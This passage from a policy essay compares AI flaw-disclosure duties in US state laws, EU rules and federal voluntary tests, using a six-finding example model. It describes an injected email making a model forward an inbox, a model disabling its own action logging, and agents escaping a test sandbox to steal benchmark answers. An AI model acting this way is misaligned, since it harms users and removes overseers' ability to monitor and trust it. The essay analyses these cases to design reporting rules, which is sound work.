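The same bill required a developer to tell the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days if its "ongoing testing and analysis" showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so. The same deadline applied if a customer credibly reported that the system had caused discrimination. Suppose a company sold a hiring tool built on a language model that matched speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs. If routine testing showed that the tool had probably affected applicants,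 the company would have had to disclose this, even if nobody had attacked the tool or complained. A company that found the bias before selling the tool would have had no such duty.

Legislators postponed the start of Colorado's law from February to June 30, 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice intervened in the case. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how legislators might write such a defence than to what protects a developer today.

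The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. It protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback from someone who believes one has occurred, through testing, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Testing includes adversarial and red-team testing but isn't limited to them, so benchmarking should qualify too. An internal review counts only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

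Unlike Colorado's defence, the Texas one doesn't mention correcting the violation, but a separate provision gives a company 60 days to do so after the attorney general notifies it. The defence will probably matter less than its wording suggests, because most of the act's prohibitions on private companies require intent. A developer that accidentally built a biased model would often not have broken the law.

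Neither defence requires a developer to tell the public what it found. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury, and could affect both states.

### The voluntary federal tests of 2026

The federal government has meanwhile moved from mandatory reports towards voluntary tests. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that told officials to build a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

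The order also called for a framework under which developers could work with the government. Among other things, they may ask whether a model qualifies and give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or any other requirement for advance approval.

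The White House finished its framework for voluntary AI safety tests in early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported this days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the government had still not published the framework.

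*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of what models could do in an attack. The tests may build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's existing agreements with major developers, under which it tests models before release for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

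These arrangements give officials their own test results, which a developer can't select or summarise. But nothing officials have said about the August framework suggests that companies must report flaws they find themselves. The tests also measure only hacking skill. They could have shown that Anthropic's model was able to break into a company, but they would not have revealed the misconfigured test environment that the break-ins also depended on.

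### Methods covered by each instrument

The table shows whether each instrument covers a serious flaw that has not yet hurt anyone, depending on how the developer found it. The last column includes flaws that staff notice in logs, code, training data or users' complaints.

| Instrument | Red teaming | Benchmark or uplift study | Routine review or complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule, red-team topic (never final) | Yes | Only on the wide reading of "red teaming" | No |
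| 2024 proposed rule, general safety topic (never final) | If the Bureau asked | If the Bureau asked | If the Bureau asked |
| Future of Life Institute's one-week duty (proposal) | Unexpected dual-use capabilities only | Unexpected dual-use capabilities only | Unexpected dual-use capabilities only |
| California, New York and Illinois, published risk summaries | Catastrophic risks, if the test falls under the developer's framework | Catastrophic risks, if the test falls under the developer's framework | Catastrophic risks, if the framework includes such reviews |
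| California, New York and Illinois, incident reports | No, if the test was designed to bring out the deception | Only deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | Only deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk |
| EU, Article 55 with the Code of Practice | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, if it undermines the case that systemic risks are acceptable |
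| Colorado's 2024 act, disclosure duty | Only if a system in use has probably discriminated | Only if a system in use has probably discriminated | Reviews only if a system in use has probably discriminated; customers' reports only if they credibly say it has |
| Colorado and Texas, defences (no duty to disclose) | Protected | Protected in Texas; probably protected in Colorado as internal review | Usually protected, with conditions |
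| US voluntary framework of August 2026 | Not known | Government tests of hacking ability only | No known duty |

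## Whether a disclosure duty should depend on the method or on the finding

Most of these laws mix method-based duties, which name an activity such as red-team testing, with finding-based duties, which name a kind of flaw. The difference is clearest when both apply to the same facts.

### Six findings about one model

Suppose a million people use a model that answers questions, reads their email and writes code. In one month, its developer learns six things:

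- A red team hides an instruction in an email, and the model forwards the user's entire inbox to a stranger.
- On a benchmark of school mathematics, the model scores four percentage points lower in Welsh than in English.
- In an uplift study, students with the model do no better than students without it at planning a harmless procedure that stands in for making a biological weapon.
- A check of the training data turns up the names and diagnoses of 3,000 hospital patients, which the model might repeat.
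- A transcript review shows that the model, while repairing a program, switched off the software that records its actions because it slowed the work down.
- A user complains that the model told her she could stop taking insulin. She ignored the advice.

The law could impose one of three disclosure duties. A red-team duty covers the results of red-team exercises. A list duty covers the results of red teaming, benchmarks and uplift studies. A severity duty covers any flaw that could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone, expose the private data of more than 1,000 people, or let the model escape its developer's monitoring.

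| Finding | Red-team duty | List duty | Severity duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team: model forwards the inbox | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Benchmark: weaker mathematics in Welsh | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Uplift study: no clear help | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Data check: patients' records | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
| Transcript review: model stops the recording | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
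| User complaint: advice to stop insulin | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed |

Four of the six findings are serious by the severity duty's standard. Officials learn of only one of them under the red-team duty and only one under the list duty. Under the severity duty they learn of all four, but not of the uplift study, whose result is reassuring, or the Welsh scores, which a school in Wales might want to know.

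What the red-team duty reveals depends on what the red team happens to find. Suppose the red team had found the insulin advice and a user had complained about the inbox. The red-team and list duties would then require disclosure of the insulin advice but not the inbox flaw, although the model would be the same. The severity duty would still require disclosure of both.

A legislator could lengthen the list of covered methods to include data checks, transcript reviews and complaints. The list would then cover nearly everything a developer does to find flaws, and the developer would have to report every result, however trivial. To avoid that, the legislator would have to add a severity threshold, and with the threshold in place the list would add little to the disclosure of serious flaws.

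A duty based on severity relies more on the developer's judgement than one based on method. The developer could argue that the insulin advice was one bad answer among millions, or that nobody has shown the model repeating a patient's record. It would have more trouble denying that it ran a red-team exercise.

### Reasons to cover more than red teaming

If developers must disclose only the flaws that red teaming finds, they can avoid the duty by giving the test another name, such as "robustness research". Renaming is easy because practitioners already use "red teaming" for many distinct techniques, as IAPS pointed out in its comments to NIST. If the duty depends on the severity of the flaw, the name of the test does not matter. A developer can still call the flaw minor or intended behaviour, but officials can compare that claim with what the flaw does. This argument is based on incentives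 rather than known cases of relabelling, since the federal red-team duty never became a permanent rule.

Serious flaws can also appear when nobody is attacking the model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a benchmark of their hacking skills. The agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking activity and confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the benchmark's answers.

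A red-team duty would probably not have covered this, because the testers wanted a measurement and weren't trying to make the agents escape. A list duty would have covered the benchmark, but OpenAI could have reported the score and left out how the agents got it. A severity duty would have covered the escape if its threshold included a model breaking out of its test environment. The escape was not an isolated case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

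Lists of methods also go out of date. IAPS recommended that standards for testing dangerous capabilities specify the outcomes to look for, such as help with obtaining a biological weapon, and leave the technique open, because rigid methods may quickly become obsolete. The recommendation was about testing rather than disclosure, but a list of reportable methods would become outdated in the same way. A list written in 2024 would probably not have included searches like the one Anthropic ran on 481 million transcripts.

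The choice resembles an older one between specific rules and broad principles. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but encourage box-ticking and adapt less well than principles. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood, and making them more specific over time. They also say regulators and third parties must closely oversee how developers apply the principles, since developers' incentives differ from the public interest. By this reasoning, a disclosure duty based on a finding's severity would need outside oversight.

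METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing AI models before release is necessary but insufficient. METR accepts that such testing makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unwanted goals during training or internal use. METR therefore also wants earlier tests, internal monitoring and disclosure of dangerous capabilities.

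Internal use can last for weeks before a model is announced. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A red-team duty could apply during those weeks, so METR's argument doesn't by itself rule out a method-based duty. But it weakens the case for a duty that covers only tests before release, because much of the evidence from internal use will come from logs and monitoring.

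### Objections to a broad duty

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out much of the industry's case for narrow duties. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum accepts that formal incident reporting has a role, but warns that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. It would leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing.

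This is a fair criticism of a duty to report every "flaw", a word whose meaning depends partly on unwritten policies. However, "red teaming" is vague too, and the forum's own members use categories based on the finding. Under an agreement they signed in March 2025, they share information about exploitable flaws, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, regardless of how a company discovered them. But the agreement is voluntary, so a member that misjudges a category doesn't risk a fine. A legal duty needs more precise definitions, with examples of what does and doesn't qualify.

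The forum also fears that too many reports would bury the important ones. Suppose 15 developers each record 2,000 flaws a year. If officials spent half an hour on each of the 30,000 reports, they would need 15,000 hours, about a year's work for eight people. If developers had to report only flaws above a severity threshold, and 2% qualified, officials could read the 600 reports in 300 hours. Developers would still have to sort all 30,000 flaws, but they already do much of that to decide what to repair first. Serious reports may take officials more than half an hour each, and suitable experts are scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing.

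Some developers may prefer not to look for flaws they would have to disclose. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter rigorous testing, and that disclosure could expose developers to lawsuits. They don't measure how strong this effect is. Any of the three duties could have it, but some are easier to avoid than others. A developer can avoid a red-team duty by cancelling the red team, but to avoid a severity duty it would also have to stop reading the logs and complaints it needs to keep the product working.

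Arnold and Llerena point out that without a required minimum amount of testing, a company whose duty begins only when it assesses a risk has a reason to skip the assessment. Legislators can reduce that temptation by setting a minimum. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that protects companies from liability arising from their reports. If its wording covered the flaw as well as the act of reporting it, a patient harmed by the insulin advice might be unable to sue a developer that had known about the problem.

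Reports can also reveal trade secrets or help attackers. A full account of the inbox flaw, for example, would include the hidden instruction that made the attack work. But a red team's report can be as dangerous as a log reviewer's, so this objection bears more on who receives reports and what they contain than on what should trigger the duty to report. METR compares the problem to newly discovered software flaws, which responsible researchers don't announce at once. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes a commitment by sixteen companies to publish what they safely can and share more with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

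A broad duty does leave officials holding a larger collection of reports, which is more attractive to thieves. In its comments on the federal proposal, METR asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to encrypt emails end to end, control access strictly and defend its staff against phishing. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so officials should collect only the technical detail they will use.

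A severity duty also leaves out null results, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent red-team campaigns and only one succeeds. Officials learn about the success but not the 19 failures, so they can't distinguish this developer from one that ran a single, successful campaign. A company that tests thoroughly may even look worse than a rival that hardly tests. If neither company reports anything, officials can't tell whether their models are safe or untested.

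Legislators could solve this by combining the two triggers. A developer would report serious flaws promptly, however it found them, and periodically summarise its planned tests, including those that found nothing. Together, these duties would disclose all six findings in the example. The developer would have two sets of paperwork, and officials would still have to keep the list of methods up to date. If they fell behind, minor or reassuring results could go unreported, but serious flaws would still be covered by the duty to report them.

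### Precedents in finance, product safety and nuclear power

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, treats red teaming separately from ordinary tests. Article 25 lists ordinary tests such as vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, performance tests and penetration tests. Firms must deal with the weaknesses these tests reveal, but DORA doesn't require them to send every result to the authorities. Under Article 26, firms that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, usually every three years, in which a red team imitates real attackers on live systems. Afterwards they must give the authorities a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. DORA also requires firms to report major incidents.

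DORA's duty to disclose test results therefore depends on the method. Relabelling is less of a danger than under an AI red-team duty, because the authorities choose the firms, approve the scope of each test and confirm that it met the requirements. The drawback, as in the six-finding example, is that a bank must repair an equally serious weakness it finds through a code review, but usually doesn't have to report it unless it causes a major incident.

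American product-safety law bases the duty to report on the finding. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. The commission's regulations mention quality-control data, independent laboratories, lawsuits and consumers' complaints as possible sources. A company must report within 24 hours, but if it is unsure, it may normally investigate for up to ten working days. It can report without admitting that the defect exists. The commission also considers what a company would have known if it had checked complaints with due care, so a company cannot rely on leaving them unread to avoid the duty.

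The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 21 regulations impose a similar duty on companies that build, run or supply nuclear plants. If a safety-related component departs from the technical requirements in its purchase documents, the company must evaluate the problem, normally within 60 days of discovering it. If the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, the company must notify the commission within two days after a responsible officer learns of it and send a written report within 30 days. It must keep its evaluations for at least five years, so inspectors can check cases in which it decided it had nothing to report.

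Companies and regulators have worked with both American duties since the 1970s, so a finding-based duty can work even when its central term, "substantial", requires judgement. But an engineer can measure whether a valve has the dimensions and materials stated in its purchase documents. Few documents describe so exactly what a language model should do. The nearest equivalents are the developer's published policies and its contracts with customers, such as the hospital's written order for summaries that list every allergy. A disclosure law could use a breach of these as a starting point for evaluation, but it would still have to deal with flaws that no document mentions.

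### Threshold and deadline

A severity threshold can be based on actual or potential harm. If reports are required only after deaths or enormous damage, officials will mostly receive reports of events they already know about, as Arnold and Llerena complain of the current state laws. Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected findings, signs of advanced biological or hacking abilities, and security failures. They think a wide threshold is reasonable if each report is short, and would keep narrow thresholds for more burdensome disclosures.

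A threshold can also be too broad. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report "any dangerous capabilities", along with security breaches and safety incidents. Read literally, that could cover much of what a leading model can do, including hacking skills its developer has already described publicly. Limiting the duty to new or unexpectedly strong capabilities would remove many of these reports.

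The developer must also be able to apply the threshold soon after a discovery. Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for thresholds that depend on whether a model used deception and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, because often only an investigation can establish these things. A simpler test is whether a model got out of its test environment or switched off its monitoring.

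The threshold should also account for how many people use the model. Even a rare error can reach many of them every day, so the developer shouldn't be able to dismiss the insulin advice as an isolated mistake.

A deadline has to balance speed against accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes the company has already found the cause. Part 21 partly avoids this by requiring a brief notice first and details later, and Arnold and Llerena suggest the same sequence when a full report would interfere with repairs. For the inbox flaw, the developer might send a few lines within three days and an explanation within a month.

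Less urgent results can wait for a regular report, but quarterly reports alone are too slow for surprises. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) both asked for extra reports between the quarterly ones. MIRI wanted them for significant unanticipated developments.

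If the regular report is tied to a model's release, staff might rush their assessments to meet the launch date. *Attaching requirements to model releases* argues that requiring the report before internal use would make the rush worse. Fixed reporting dates avoid this, but a dangerous model may then be in use for weeks before the next report. A duty to disclose serious flaws promptly would cover part of that gap.

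### Recipients and contents

Officials need the expertise to understand a report, the security to protect it and the authority to act on it. Kolt and colleagues add independence to these requirements, and doubt that one government body will suit every subject. A specialist in biological weapons may have little use for the inbox flaw, while a cybersecurity agency could warn other companies about it. IAPS suggested that the Bureau sort reports and pass each to the bodies that need it.

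Other developers sometimes need the information as well, because the same attack can work on several companies' models. Kolt and colleagues propose giving them reports about risks and safeguards, but sharing details of how a company trains its models only with governments. Only developers that contribute reports would receive any. This rule rewards participation, but an exception for urgent flaws would help small companies that have nothing to contribute and could otherwise miss a warning they need.

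A report should explain the method even when the finding triggers the duty, because readers need to know the method to judge the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and which safeguards OpenAI had removed. A model that escapes only after testers remove its safeguards presents a different risk from one that escapes as a finished product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both before and after adding safeguards.

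The details that matter depend on how the developer found the flaw:

| Source of the finding | What the report should explain |
|---|---|
| Red team | The testers' instructions and access, the number of attempts, and any campaigns that failed |
| Benchmark | The questions, the scoring rule, the number of tries and the model's settings |
| Uplift study | The participants, the task, and the result for each group |
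| Data check | How much data staff searched, and what the filters could miss |
| Transcript review | How many transcripts staff searched, from what period, and how they chose cases to read |
| User complaint | Whether staff could reproduce the problem, and how many similar complaints they found |

A short first notice can't contain all this, so developers have to preserve the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. These records help show whether an incident came from the system itself, its surroundings (such as an instruction planted on a web page), or the agent misunderstanding its user. In the example, investigators would want to know whether the model understood it was switching off its monitoring or mistook the software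 for an ordinary program that was wasting time.

### Reports from outsiders

A developer can disclose what an outsider finds only if the outsider's report reaches the developer. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that they accept different kinds of report. Four accept only vulnerabilities (Anthropic's, Google's, the CERT Coordination Center's and one of OpenAI's two). Three accept only incidents, which they define differently. The other five also accept hazards, and four of those accept incidents too, with some limits.

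Suppose the woman who received the insulin advice wants to use one of these channels. Nobody has been hurt and nobody could easily exploit the error, so it is best described as a hazard. Only the five broader channels clearly accept reports of hazards, and none of them belongs to a developer. She could still press the feedback button in the product, but she couldn't be sure anyone would treat her message as a safety report.

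The channels also differ widely in how much information they collect. OpenAI's form for vulnerabilities has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Long forms help the people who sort reports but can discourage people from submitting them. Only three channels allow anonymous reports. Eight coordinate with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' models.

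FLARE-AI, the reporting system from Longpre and colleagues, accepts every kind of flaw and sorts them afterwards. Reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Merely possessing such material may be illegal, so the system directs reporters to the proper authorities and doesn't take the evidence. For other flaws, reporters must answer six questions, plus any others that are relevant, and the system can send one report to several organisations. This is a practical answer to the fear that accepting every kind of flaw must produce chaos, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

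A disclosure law would also have to specify when an outsider's complaint starts the time limit for the developer to report a flaw. If every message started it, a single hoax could create a legal duty. If it started only once the developer had confirmed the flaw, the developer could delay by investigating slowly. As a compromise modeled on the product-safety approach, the law could give the developer a short period to investigate after receiving a credible complaint, then require it to report the flaw unless it had good reason to reject the complaint.

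Outsiders need protection too, because looking for flaws can breach a company's terms of use or a computer-crime law. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills, four of them already law, from seven states. None creates new liability for researchers, but none has a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io expects developers to refuse more legitimate security requests as they try to show they are preventing cyberattacks. Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed. This excludes authorised tests, but doesn't stop a developer from blocking the researcher who runs them.
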